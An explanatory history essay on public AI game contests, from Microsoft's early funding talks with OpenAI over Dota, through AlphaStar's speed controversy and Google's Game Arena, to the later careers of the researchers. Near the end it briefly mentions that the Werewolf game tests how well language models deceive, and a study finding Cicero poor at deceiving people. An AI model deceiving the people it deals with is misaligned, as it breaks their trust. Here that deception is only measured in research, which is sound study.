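Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was willing to break even, or to take a loss small enough to count as marketing, because publicity from "someone like Sam and Elon" would help Azure, but he wouldn't "take a complete bath". A few days later, his team calculated that Microsoft would lose about $150 million, and he called the deal a non-starter. To make financial sense, he wrote, it would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*.

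Altman came back with a smaller proposal. OpenAI would work with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, and share its technology in exchange for more support for the Dota research. The Xbox team liked the idea but did not want to pay for the additional $35 million to $50 million of computing OpenAI requested.

OpenAI signed a contract with Google instead. PC Gamer suggests that the 256 processors behind OpenAI Five came from Microsoft, but Berner and colleagues write that the training system ran on Google's cloud. They also thank engineers at Azure, so OpenAI probably used some of Microsoft's machines too. OpenAI, which Musk had helped found out of fear of DeepMind, thus trained its best-known program mostly on computers rented from Google, DeepMind's owner.

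The five-player game turned out to need much less than $300 million of computing. The 1,536 graphics processors that updated the network at the peak would have cost $7.6 million at Microsoft's 2016 list price if they had all run for the program's 180 days of active training. Even if the other processors, which ran the games and chose the moves, had cost several times as much, the total would have been far below Altman's figure. He may have overestimated how much computing the game needed or wanted the machines for other research as well.

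### "Machines beating humans"

Microsoft's executives also disagreed about whether they should want OpenAI to win at Dota. Zander told Nadella that marketing staff had taken his earlier guidance to mean "we don't want 'machines beating humans'" and did not support promoting the project. Zander thought they were taking him too literally. Microsoft sold software that was meant to help people do their jobs, so its marketing staff faced a problem similar to IBM's after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

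The argument resumed in January 2018, when Nadella asked his colleagues about further support for OpenAI. He wrote that, from what Musk was telling everyone, OpenAI was close to big breakthroughs in AGI. He added that OpenAI was clearly pushing AI further than anyone at Microsoft, but that Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing from the work.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that AGI was near. He complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a "bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", graphics processors that OpenAI could have rented anywhere. According to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. He wrote that Altman was "all about gaming and beating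 human champions perhaps motivated by DeepMind".

Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher who is now Microsoft's chief scientist, had tried to interest Brockman in a project in which AI would extend human abilities instead of beating people. Brockman was friendly but did not seem keen. Horvitz suspected that OpenAI's Dota work came from "a need to show how AI can crush humans", which would help Musk argue that everyone should be worried about AI.

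Both suspicions have some support. OpenAI's founders measured themselves against DeepMind. Three weeks after the exchange at Microsoft, Brockman told Musk that Dota and AlphaGo had together "validated" self-play as a path forward. On the evening of the Dendi match, Musk also used it to warn people about AI, as Horvitz described. But he had originally wanted a big result for recruitment. Brockman had little reason to frighten anyone, and in 2019 he presented the OG match as a chance for people to connect with an unfamiliar kind of intelligence.

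Scott's strongest reason to keep helping OpenAI was fear of what it might do without Microsoft. He imagined it going "to Amazon in a huff" and insulting Azure "on the way out". Tanzer had already noticed OpenAI's people visiting "across the lake", where Amazon has its headquarters. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave, criticise Azure and produce a big innovation for a competitor. Scott also wrote that OpenAI was building credibility among AI researchers very fast and "recruiting well", though he wasn't sure that its goodwill was worth the price.

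In March 2018 Scott learned that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, and he emailed colleagues to ask whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had paid to bring together so many machine-learning experts so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers used the email against Microsoft eight years later.

### The first billion

OpenAI and Microsoft were talking again before OpenAI Five beat OG on 13 April 2019, so the win may have helped to close their deal but can't have started it. On 17 December 2018, when OpenAI Five had lost both its public games against professional teams, Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. On 6 March 2019, five days before OpenAI announced its new capped-profit company, Altman wrote that OpenAI was discussing a "multi-billion dollar investment",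 without naming the investor.

By then, OpenAI was also ending its Dota research. In the December email, Altman wrote that after the final tournament OpenAI would regard the type of reinforcement learning behind the bot as "complete", and that the company was making fast progress on language. Brockman told the audience at the OG match that this was OpenAI Five's final public event.

On 12 June 2019, Scott explained his change of mind in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder (Internal Tech Emails, 2024, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). He wrote that he had been highly dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt", and called this "a mistake". He began to take them more seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built to create language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. He then looked into how far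 Microsoft was behind Google in training such models and became "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this".

Nadella testified before the trial that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself. Nadella said that he and Scott had nonetheless decided to invest in OpenAI because its work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than the alternatives. He was speaking after ChatGPT had made the promise of language models obvious, but Scott gave nearly the same reason in June 2019, so hindsight can't explain it.

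Scott's email is also the best evidence that the games contributed something. He thought the laboratories had reused their game-playing infrastructure for language, and if so, Dota helped OpenAI build what Microsoft paid for. But he was an outsider describing three laboratories at once, and his comparison with Google was about Microsoft's weakness rather than OpenAI's strength. The reuse OpenAI described was in robotics, where it used the Dota training system to train a robot hand. OpenAI's engineers probably carried over what they had learned about running large experiments, but the emails don't show how much this mattered for its language models.

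The game also earned OpenAI some credibility at Microsoft. Nadella noticed the Dendi match the day it happened, and Scott remarked on OpenAI's reputation five months later. This kept Microsoft interested in an organisation it might otherwise have dismissed as an expensive customer. But the Dota win did not persuade the same executives to spend money, since they had already seen it when they refused to pay for the next stage.

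OpenAI also had much more to offer Microsoft in 2019 than in 2017, when it was a nonprofit asking for cheap hardware and had no shares to sell. For its $1 billion, Microsoft received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing, and an effective veto over major decisions, because it had contributed 85% of the investors' money. The licence met Nadella's complaint that none of OpenAI's research came back to Microsoft. Hood thought the limit on investors' returns hardly mattered, because it was "larger than 90% of public companies", and she expected Microsoft to earn more from selling Azure to OpenAI than from the investment itself.

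In March 2018, more than a year before OpenAI Five beat OG, Zilis told Musk in notes that four or five large companies were interested in investing with capped returns and seemed willing to do so just to gain access. This casts doubt on Nadella's statement at the trial, reported by GeekWire, that Microsoft had taken an enormous risk on a laboratory that no one else was willing to fund. But Zilis's information came from Altman, who was trying to raise the money, and interest did not guarantee investment.

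## AlphaStar and the public contests that followed, 2019 to 2026

On 24 January 2019, while OpenAI was training its program for the match against OG, DeepMind revealed in a live broadcast that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft II players. Within a year both laboratories had stopped staging such matches.

### Why StarCraft

DeepMind and Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft, announced their project in November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they chose the game mainly because it was popular and hard for AI. A popular game has very strong players to test a program against, and many people who can judge how difficult the game is.

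Like Dota, StarCraft hides most of the map and offers an enormous choice of actions. It also has no single best strategy. DeepMind compared it to rock-paper-scissors, because army A can beat army B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-led AlphaStar, had been on the university team that won the first annual contest between StarCraft programs in 2010, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Five days after OpenAI's bot beat Dendi in August 2017, Vinyals (2017) reported in *StarCraft II* that DeepMind's learning programs could not yet make significant progress on the full game.

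### Learning from people, then from a league

AlphaStar began by copying people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2019) describes training a neural network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, all played by people in the top 22%. This training alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of the people on Blizzard's public server.

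AlphaStar then had to improve by playing, but in a game like StarCraft, ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies. A program may learn to switch from army A to C, then to B, and then back to A, forgetting each time how to beat the strategy it abandoned. In a smaller experiment, a program that trained only against its current self earned a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of one that also played its old versions. But it won only 46% of games against the old version that was hardest for it to beat, compared with about 70% for the other program.

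DeepMind therefore trained 12 programs together in what it called the league. Three *main agents*, one for each of StarCraft's races, were meant to play people. The other nine, called *exploiters*, were trained to find weaknesses. Three of these concentrated on beating the main agents, and six looked for strategies that no program in the league could counter. DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of all 12 as extra opponents and had almost 900 by the end.

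A main agent played half its games against frozen copies, meeting the difficult ones more often. If *x* is its chance of beating a particular copy, it chose that copy with a probability proportional to

(1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>

where *p* controls how strongly it concentrates on hard opponents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 2 and there are three copies, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. It never plays a copy that it always beats.

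The exploiters did automatically what OpenAI's engineers had done by hand in 2017, when they added the magic wand to their bot's training.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar depended on human games throughout its training. It lost reward for straying too far from the network that copied people, and sometimes gained reward for following the opening of a human game chosen at random. Without any human data, its rating in the smaller experiment fell from 1,540 to 149, below the 418 of the easiest opponent built into StarCraft II. A program has to take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won, so random play almost never finds a good plan. OpenAI Five managed without human games partly because its designers also rewarded it for smaller successes during play.

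### Two 5–0 wins and a loss

When asked at Blizzard's convention on 3 November 2018 whether people could play AlphaStar that day, Vinyals said it was "still a bit early in the research". AlphaStar beat TLO on 12 December and MaNa a week later. DeepMind kept the results secret until the January broadcast, as it had with AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui.

TLO was at a disadvantage because he specialised in the Zerg race and AlphaStar could only play Protoss against Protoss. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players, so his defeat is much better evidence of AlphaStar's skill. But both men faced a different version of the program in every game, so they couldn't study a single opponent as Kasparov had in 1996.

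In January, MaNa won the only game he played live by exploiting an obvious flaw in how the program managed its units. That version had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and had trained for seven days, half as long as the versions that beat him. Korzekwa attributes the program's loss mainly to these two handicaps. But MaNa had also had five games to learn such programs' weaknesses, and one game isn't enough to tell which of the three factors mattered most.

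### Did AlphaStar win by clicking faster?

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, the usual measure of a StarCraft player's speed, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that the program had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later it clarified that TLO's average was high because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

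A few seconds can decide a fight in StarCraft, so averages over a whole game are not very informative. Korzekwa examined five-second bursts in AlphaStar's games against MaNa and in 15 games between professionals.

| Measure (APM) | AlphaStar | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the second game against MaNa | 180 | 270 (MaNa) |
| Fastest five seconds of that game | 495 | 615 (MaNa) |
| Fastest five seconds of a fight | Above 400 on 14 occasions | Usually 200 to 350 |
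| Lowest peak with which a player still won | Just under 500 | 215 |

MaNa reached 615 actions per minute early in the game by switching between his workers and his main building without giving either orders. AlphaStar concentrated its actions in fights, where nearly all of them were useful. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 450 in a fight, and concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the result.

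Other critics gave higher figures. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, summarises an essay by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who put AlphaStar's speed above 1,000 actions per minute (APM) over five-second periods. DeepMind had limited the program to 600 APM over any five seconds and 300 APM over a full minute. But the game's counter counts some actions more than once, so a program could stay within the limit while the screen showed 1,000.

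Pietikäinen suspected that AlphaStar had copied people's habit of making pointless clicks, and that DeepMind had raised the limit on its actions per minute (APM) to leave it enough useful ones. One forum user replied that pointless clicks can't win a fight, so if AlphaStar made many of them, its APM overstated its real speed. Another thought that in most fights it clicked about as often as MaNa, but that its clicks were better. AlphaStar never missed because it gave its orders as coordinates, whereas a person has to move a mouse to the right spot.

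In the ten private games, AlphaStar also received details of every visible unit at once, while its opponents had to move a camera to look at each area. This saved it many actions and made it easier to fight in several places. DeepMind answered that AlphaStar switched its attention about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the two men did. But that figure describes where the program was acting, and the complaint was about how much it could see.

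### The second version

DeepMind rebuilt the test in response. The new AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The old limit had allowed 50, although the two limits may not count actions in the same way. The new version also used a camera view and played all three races. TLO, who helped set the restrictions, called the result "very fair" in DeepMind's announcement, but he is a listed co-author of the *Nature* paper, so he wasn't an independent judge. MaNa also welcomed the limits, but said he could still see weaknesses.

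In the team's experiments with different speed limits, slowing AlphaStar down made it much weaker, as its critics would have predicted, but allowing it more actions also made it weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster program spends its training perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. If so, AlphaStar's speed in January may have compensated for weaknesses in its strategy.

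From July 2019 the program played anonymously on Blizzard's European server against people who had agreed to the possibility of facing it. The final version won 61 of its 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. DeepMind placed it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, or roughly the top 135. In January 2019 DeepMind had estimated the camera version's rating at over 7,000, based on games against other copies of AlphaStar. Against people, the October version rated between 5,835 and 6,275. Tighter limits on the program may account for some of the difference, but results against copies of itself are also a poor guide to how a program will do against unfamiliar opponents.

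Vinyals and colleagues note that the anonymous test could not measure how AlphaStar would cope with opponents who played it repeatedly and looked for flaws, as thousands of people had done with OpenAI Five that April. Players worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's because three accounts had played exactly the same number of games, and DeepMind began switching accounts to hide it. DeepMind declared the StarCraft challenge complete, although Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and was "not yet even close" to world champion level.

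### Why the laboratories stopped

Cost is the easiest explanation to check. Each of the league's 12 programs used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, for a total of about 405,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $8 per chip-hour, the TPUs cost $3.2 million. The ordinary processors that ran 16,000 games at a time for each program were an additional cost. Large companies could easily afford this, but a laboratory's best engineers and chips can't work on two projects at once, and by 2019 language-model projects were competing for both.

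The publicity had become less valuable. More than 55,000 people watched the January broadcast, according to Stokel-Walker (2019), in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*, little more than half the peak for the English-language stream of AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol. StarCraft is also hard for non-players to follow, and much of the discussion afterwards was about clicking. Vinyals and colleagues write that nobody has a "universally accepted notion of fairness" for real-time matches between people and machines, so any similar match would have risked the same argument. DeepMind's conduct fits this explanation, since a company looking for headlines would have challenged the world champion next, and DeepMind chose an anonymous test instead. But DeepMind did not give weak publicity as a reason for stopping.

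In 2019 the laboratories were publicly optimistic that skill at games would carry over to real tasks. DeepMind expected AlphaStar's techniques to help with weather prediction and language understanding, and Vinyals and colleagues mentioned self-driving cars and personal assistants. Brockman said at the OG match that similar technology could lead to robots that care for elderly people. These were promotional claims, and there were good reasons to doubt them. AlphaStar needed a simulator that could run thousands of games at once and nearly a million human games to copy, and few real tasks provide both. The laboratories may have had such doubts in private, but the public record doesn't show that they stopped because of them.

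The success of language models is the best-supported explanation, at least for OpenAI. A month before the AlphaStar broadcast, Altman emailed Musk about finishing with Dota and making fast progress on language, so the dispute over clicking can't have influenced him. OpenAI had therefore decided to move on four months before its greatest Dota win. It didn't plan to abandon Dota entirely, since Brockman still expected "other Dota projects" when he announced the last public event.

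DeepMind probably had a different reason for stopping. It said it had met its goal, and by then programs had also beaten the champions of chess, Go and Dota, so few famous games remained. AlphaStar itself used a transformer, a type of network that came from language research and was later used in ChatGPT. DeepMind's researchers therefore knew about the methods that would replace game-playing as the field's main attraction, but nothing they said in 2019 suggests that they stopped because of them.

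### Google's Game Arena

Google returned to public contests in August 2025 with Game Arena, a series on its data-science competition website, Kaggle, in which language models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives a technical reason for using games. Models were getting close to full marks on existing tests, and some might have memorised the answers. Tests in which people judge the responses avoid these problems but depend on the judges' tastes. A game produces a clear winner, and it gets harder as the opponents improve.

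Eight models, including entries from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI, played in the opening chess tournament on 5–7 August, according to the Chess.com article *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025). OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Grok had knocked out Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best entry, in the semi-finals. The grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Magnus Carlsen commentated, according to Chessdom.

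The broadcast games were a small part of the contest. According to Chessdom, the organisers said that each pair of models had played more than 40 matches out of public view to produce the ranking. Eight models make 28 pairs, for a total of more than 1,120 matches. By basing its ranking on these matches, Game Arena largely avoids the complaint that Deep Blue had proved itself in only six games.

The tournament was interesting because it tested how well general-purpose models could play a game that nobody had built them for. Programs had been playing chess well for decades, and Liberatore (2025), in *OpenAI triumphs over Grok at chess*, points out that only specialised ones such as Stockfish and AlphaZero play at the highest level. The skill of general-purpose models is hard to turn into a headline, and Liberatore's article presented the final as a contest between Musk and Altman.

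In February 2026 Google added two hidden-information games, poker and Werewolf, to Game Arena. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the secret werewolves among them through conversation, while the werewolves lie to survive. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says the game can safely test how well a model deceives and detects deception. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, also reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and Werewolf rankings. Google called the platform independent, but owned it and entered the leading models. Kasparov had objected to IBM's similar position in 1997. Google has a better defence than IBM had, because its models lost the first tournament and rival laboratories' models play under the same rules.

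Others now use games to test AI without holding a public event. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each language model an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its games against the three strongest programs written by people. The benchmark measures coding more than play, so this result doesn't reflect on AlphaStar, which learned to play directly and trained for weeks.

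### Musk's League of Legends challenge

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match like the earlier ones, to see whether Grok 5, a model xAI had not yet released, could beat the best human team at *League of Legends* in 2026. The reigning world champions, the South Korean team T1, replied that they were ready, and a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, answered "Let's Discuss" (Sheep Esports, 2025).

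Musk's rules dealt with most of the complaints about AlphaStar. Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and it would react and click no faster than a person (VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). The camera would also make up for the game's lack of an interface, which had ruled it out for OpenAI in 2016. Musk added that Grok 5 could play "any game just by reading the instructions and experimenting". This would be a far greater achievement than AlphaStar's, since some programs in the AlphaStar league had needed the equivalent of 200 years of play to master a single game.

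The match had almost certainly not taken place by November 2026. There were no reports by then that anyone had played it or called it off, and the press would certainly have covered a match between Musk's company and the world champions. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) had said that xAI expected to launch Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In spring 2026, International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* (2026) was still discussing whether the match would happen in the form Musk had proposed.

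### Mathematics in place of a match

Some announcements about mathematics now serve the same purpose as a public match. When Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the company got much of what IBM and DeepMind had paid for by staging matches. The contest already existed, and people understand what a gold medal means. The human competitors had answered the same questions, and a marking scheme decided the score. No champion had to agree to play, and there could be no complaints about clicking speed, as there had been with AlphaStar.

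A proof of an unsolved problem can serve the same purpose without a human opponent. It also has a practical value that a win at StarCraft lacks, because other mathematicians can check it and build on it. But few people can follow such a proof, whereas millions watched Lee Sedol lose and could understand the result without explanation.

### Attention and money

Neither AlphaStar nor the later contests led to funding comparable with the trillion won South Korea pledged for AI after AlphaGo's win. DeepMind already had Google's support, and the companies in Game Arena were raising money based on products that people use every day. A chess ranking might influence a customer choosing between two models, but no investment has been traced to such a ranking.

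The attention cost less than before. IBM spent about $5 million staging its second match against Kasparov. Musk issued his challenge in a single post, which drew replies from the world champions and coverage in several countries without a game being played. Google drew on the audiences of chess and poker stars, including the poker champion Liv Boeree, who helped present its February 2026 broadcasts.

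Some of the new contests are between people. *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Sequoia and the trading company Citadel Securities invited students to build poker-playing programs, with a $100,000 grand prize. Abhishek Malani, the Sequoia partner who proposed the tournament, said that AI could now write most code and that the best people stood out by their creativity and choice of problems. "It's not like we're recruiting," he said, though he also hoped to reach "this generation of founders".

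## Hiring and the careers of the people who built the systems

People claim that the matches drew recruits into the field or to a particular laboratory, and that building the programs trained people who went on to lead more important work. The second claim is harder to check. Recruits can at least say why they applied for a job, but laboratories put their strongest people on their best-known projects, and those people might have done just as well elsewhere.

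### Recruits who credit AlphaGo

Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who built OpenAI's Dota bots, went to the same high school in Poland, and both say that AlphaGo changed their plans. In CEOInterviews' *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), Pachocki recalls that he was working on theoretical computer science because he expected real machine reasoning to need much larger computers and much better mathematical foundations. Part of his evidence was that no algorithm could compete with the best humans at Go. Then DeepMind used the kind of neural network that recognises images to guide AlphaGo's search, and he began to doubt that AI needed so much theory first. He adds that a program that won with better hand-made rules might not have persuaded him.

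DeepMind's success helped its closest rival, OpenAI, staff the Dota project. Sidor had gone to MIT to study robotics after watching the first *Iron Man* film, and he thought about dropping out. Rebuilding DeepMind's Atari program got him interested in reinforcement learning, and AlphaGo convinced him to work on AI. DeepMind rejected his application after he couldn't answer questions about machine-learning theory. He then joined OpenAI, where several Polish friends were also heading.

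In *My Path to Machine Learning* (Modern Descartes, 2017), Brian Lee, a software engineer and Go player, describes leaving his job in May 2016 to learn the theory behind AlphaGo and building a small copy of it, which he called MuGo. He applied to DeepMind "because of AlphaGo", and it rejected him after he spoke to at least seven people there. He took a job at Verily, another company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. His account is the best evidence of the group because he wrote it only a year after the Seoul match and had no reputation in AI to protect.

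Misha Laskin, a physicist who had started a company, says he went into AI because of AlphaGo. In Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, he describes move 37 as a sign that the program could find creative solutions. He now runs a company with one of AlphaGo's engineers, so the story also helps his business.

The research alone, without the public match, may have persuaded some of these recruits. DeepMind had already described the feature that persuaded Pachocki, a vision network guiding a search, in a paper published six weeks before Lee Sedol's first game. Brian Lee says his jaw dropped when he read about the win over Fan Hui. He watched all five games of the Seoul match live, but says he already expected AlphaGo to win. Only Laskin points to something that happened in the match.

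The evidence that OpenAI's own matches helped it hire is weaker, although Musk had asked for a striking result in 2016 partly to attract talent. Pachocki and Sidor joined before the match against Dendi. Pachocki was drawn by friends who worked there and by his interview with Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, while Sidor also mentions the serious funding. Three months after the match, Sam Altman told Y Combinator that he often heard from people who dreamed of working at OpenAI but thought they needed a doctorate in AI first. He didn't connect their interest to Dota.

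### The recruits nobody has heard from

These four accounts show that AlphaGo brought some able people into AI, but not how many. Interviewers asked three of the four how they got started in AI because those three had become successful. Pachocki and Sidor also told their stories together, nine years after the match, to an interviewer who already knew Pachocki. People who watched the match, took a course and gave up have probably left no account, and neither have people who joined DeepMind for the salary.

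The main difficulty in judging AlphaGo's effect on careers is that deep learning was booming at the same time. In his account, Laskin describes noticing the field "taking off" before he mentions AlphaGo. Noam Brown, a researcher whose career began with poker programs, remembers deep reinforcement learning as "the hot thing" during his doctorate, and he dates the excitement to DeepMind's Atari results, which involved no public match. People who sincerely credit AlphaGo may be naming the most memorable of several influences from that period.

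Enrolment figures could help separate the match's effect from the boom's, because Go matters much more in South Korea and China than in Europe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applications for AI courses rose 60% in South Korea between 2015 and 2017 and 45% in Germany. The 15-point difference would be a rough estimate of the match's extra effect in a country that follows Go. That estimate could be too high, because South Korea's supply of software engineers was recovering from a long decline at the time, which would make any growth look larger.

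Rising salaries would be weaker evidence still, since DeepMind and OpenAI were already bidding against each other for staff before the match.

### What became of the teams

IBM's teams left the fewest successors. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, left for other computer companies, including Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. His colleague Murray Campbell told an interviewer that the rise of machine learning had driven most of the progress since 1997 (Yao, *25 Years Ago Today*, 2022). Deep Blue had made little use of machine learning. Gerald Tesauro is the clearest link between IBM's contests, because he worked on Deep Blue and then on Watson's strategy for buzzing and betting. David Ferrucci, who led Watson, left IBM in 2012 for the hedge fund Bridgewater and later founded an AI company, Elemental Cognition.

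DeepMind's Go and StarCraft teams have had much more influence on today's AI companies. The core AlphaGo team never had more than about 12 people, according to IT Brew (2025), and at least three people who worked on the program have since founded companies. The table lists the latest recorded positions of some of the people behind the matches.

| Person | Game project | Latest position on record |
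|---|---|---|
| David Silver | AlphaGo, AlphaStar | Founder of Ineffable Intelligence (September 2026) |
| Junhyuk Oh, Wojciech Czarnecki, Chris Apps | AlphaStar | "Cofounders" at Ineffable Intelligence (September 2026) |
| Ioannis Antonoglou | AlphaGo | Co-founder of Reflection (2026) |
| Thore Graepel | AlphaGo | Co-founder of Metis Reasoning (October 2026) |
| Jakub Pachocki | OpenAI's Dota bots | Chief scientist, OpenAI (March 2026) |
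| Szymon Sidor | OpenAI's Dota bots | Technical fellow, OpenAI (July 2025) |
| Noam Brown | Libratus (poker) | Researcher, OpenAI (2026) |

Silver left DeepMind around the start of 2026. In April his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. The company wants to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, the method most closely associated with Silver. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of the six senior people who joined him that year had worked with him on AlphaStar.

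Antonoglou worked on DeepMind's Atari program before AlphaGo, and later led the part of Gemini's training that uses human feedback. Reflection, which he founded with Laskin, has raised $2.13 billion, according to London Tech Week's *Misha Laskin*. Graepel's new laboratory focuses on reasoning, and one of its founders complained that the arguments today's models produce "basically can't be trusted" (Constantin 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). Oriol Vinyals, who co-led AlphaStar, stayed at Google and became one of Gemini's technical leaders.

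Investors have put about $3.2 billion into Ineffable and Reflection, almost four times what South Korea promised for AI after the Seoul match. Silver's record with games must have helped, since he proposes to use the same approach. But Antonoglou and Laskin had also worked on Gemini, and investors were backing many start-ups founded by people from the big laboratories, including Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who isn't known for work on games.

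Pachocki and Sidor's account of the Dota project is the most direct evidence that people learned something from a game that they used later. They planned to enlarge an existing algorithm until it failed, then study why. "And the thing is it didn't fail", Pachocki says, and they spent two years finding and removing whatever kept them from enlarging it further. Sidor had to play about 500 hours of Dota before he could follow what the program was doing.

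Pachocki and Sidor later worked on language models with the same patient engineering that had improved the Dota bot. Training works best when each batch of text is an independent sample of the whole collection, but OpenAI's batches weren't, because its engineers had taken shortcuts to handle so much data. The two spent a few days designing a better system and a few more building it, and the models learned slightly better. It is impossible to say how much of this approach they learned from Dota, since Pachocki had been solving hard programming problems in competitions since before high school.

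### Noam Brown: the poker matches

Noam Brown's career is the best case for the view that games trained people for later work. The idea that a program should spend more computation before each decision runs from his poker programs to OpenAI's language models.

In 2015, his group at Carnegie Mellon challenged four professionals to 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown (2026) recalls in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, that the group's program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is a bet that one player must make at the start of each hand.) The total loss was about 7,300 big blinds. In January 2017, Claudico's successor, Libratus, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

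Poker programs could not simply copy the search that worked in chess and Go, because players can't see each other's cards. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the difficulty with a coin. Suppose Ann flips it and hides the result from Bob. She can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails, or she can make Bob guess how it landed. If he guesses right, she pays him $1, and if he guesses wrong, he pays her $1.

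Bob should guess heads 25% of the time. If the coin is heads, Ann then gains 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1, or 50 cents, by making him guess, the same as she gets by selling. If it is tails, she loses 50 cents either way, so she can't profit from knowing the result. If tails were instead the side that sells for a gain, Bob should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the rules of the guessing game are the same. His best move depends on what Ann could have earned by selling, so he can't work it out from the current position alone.

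Libratus dealt with this in two stages. Before the match, it computed a complete strategy, called a *blueprint*, for a simplified version of poker that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During the match, from the third of the four betting rounds, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, recomputing it after every bet its opponent made. These calculations accounted for what the opponent could have expected to win by playing differently, which is the information Bob needs.

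Brown and Sandholm tested the method on smaller versions of poker by calculating how much a perfect opponent could win from each program, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In one version, a blueprint that sorted the possible hands into 200 groups lost 685. Using 20,000 groups, a hundred times as many, only reduced the loss to 346. Keeping the 200 groups but recomputing the strategy during play reduced it to 113. Brown has since said, in remarks quoted by VentureBeat, that 20 seconds of computation during a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer, and that he first thought the result was a bug.

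Brown already had this method before the 2017 match, but the match made him well known. In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, from The Transcript Desk, he says he was "a pretty unknown grad student" whose whole career came down to a poker game. The team couldn't afford to hire professionals for testing, so nobody knew before the match whether people would adapt and find weaknesses in the program's play.

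### From poker to Diplomacy and reasoning models

Brown moved to Facebook, now Meta, and worked on Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. He then helped to build Cicero, a program for *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. *Diplomacy* was a new kind of problem because self-play can teach a program habits that human allies don't understand. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero predicted what every player was likely to do and chose a plan before each message. A language model then wrote a message to fit that plan, and filters removed messages that made no sense or gave away too much.

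Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its success seems to have depended more on planning than on conversation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deceiving and persuading them.

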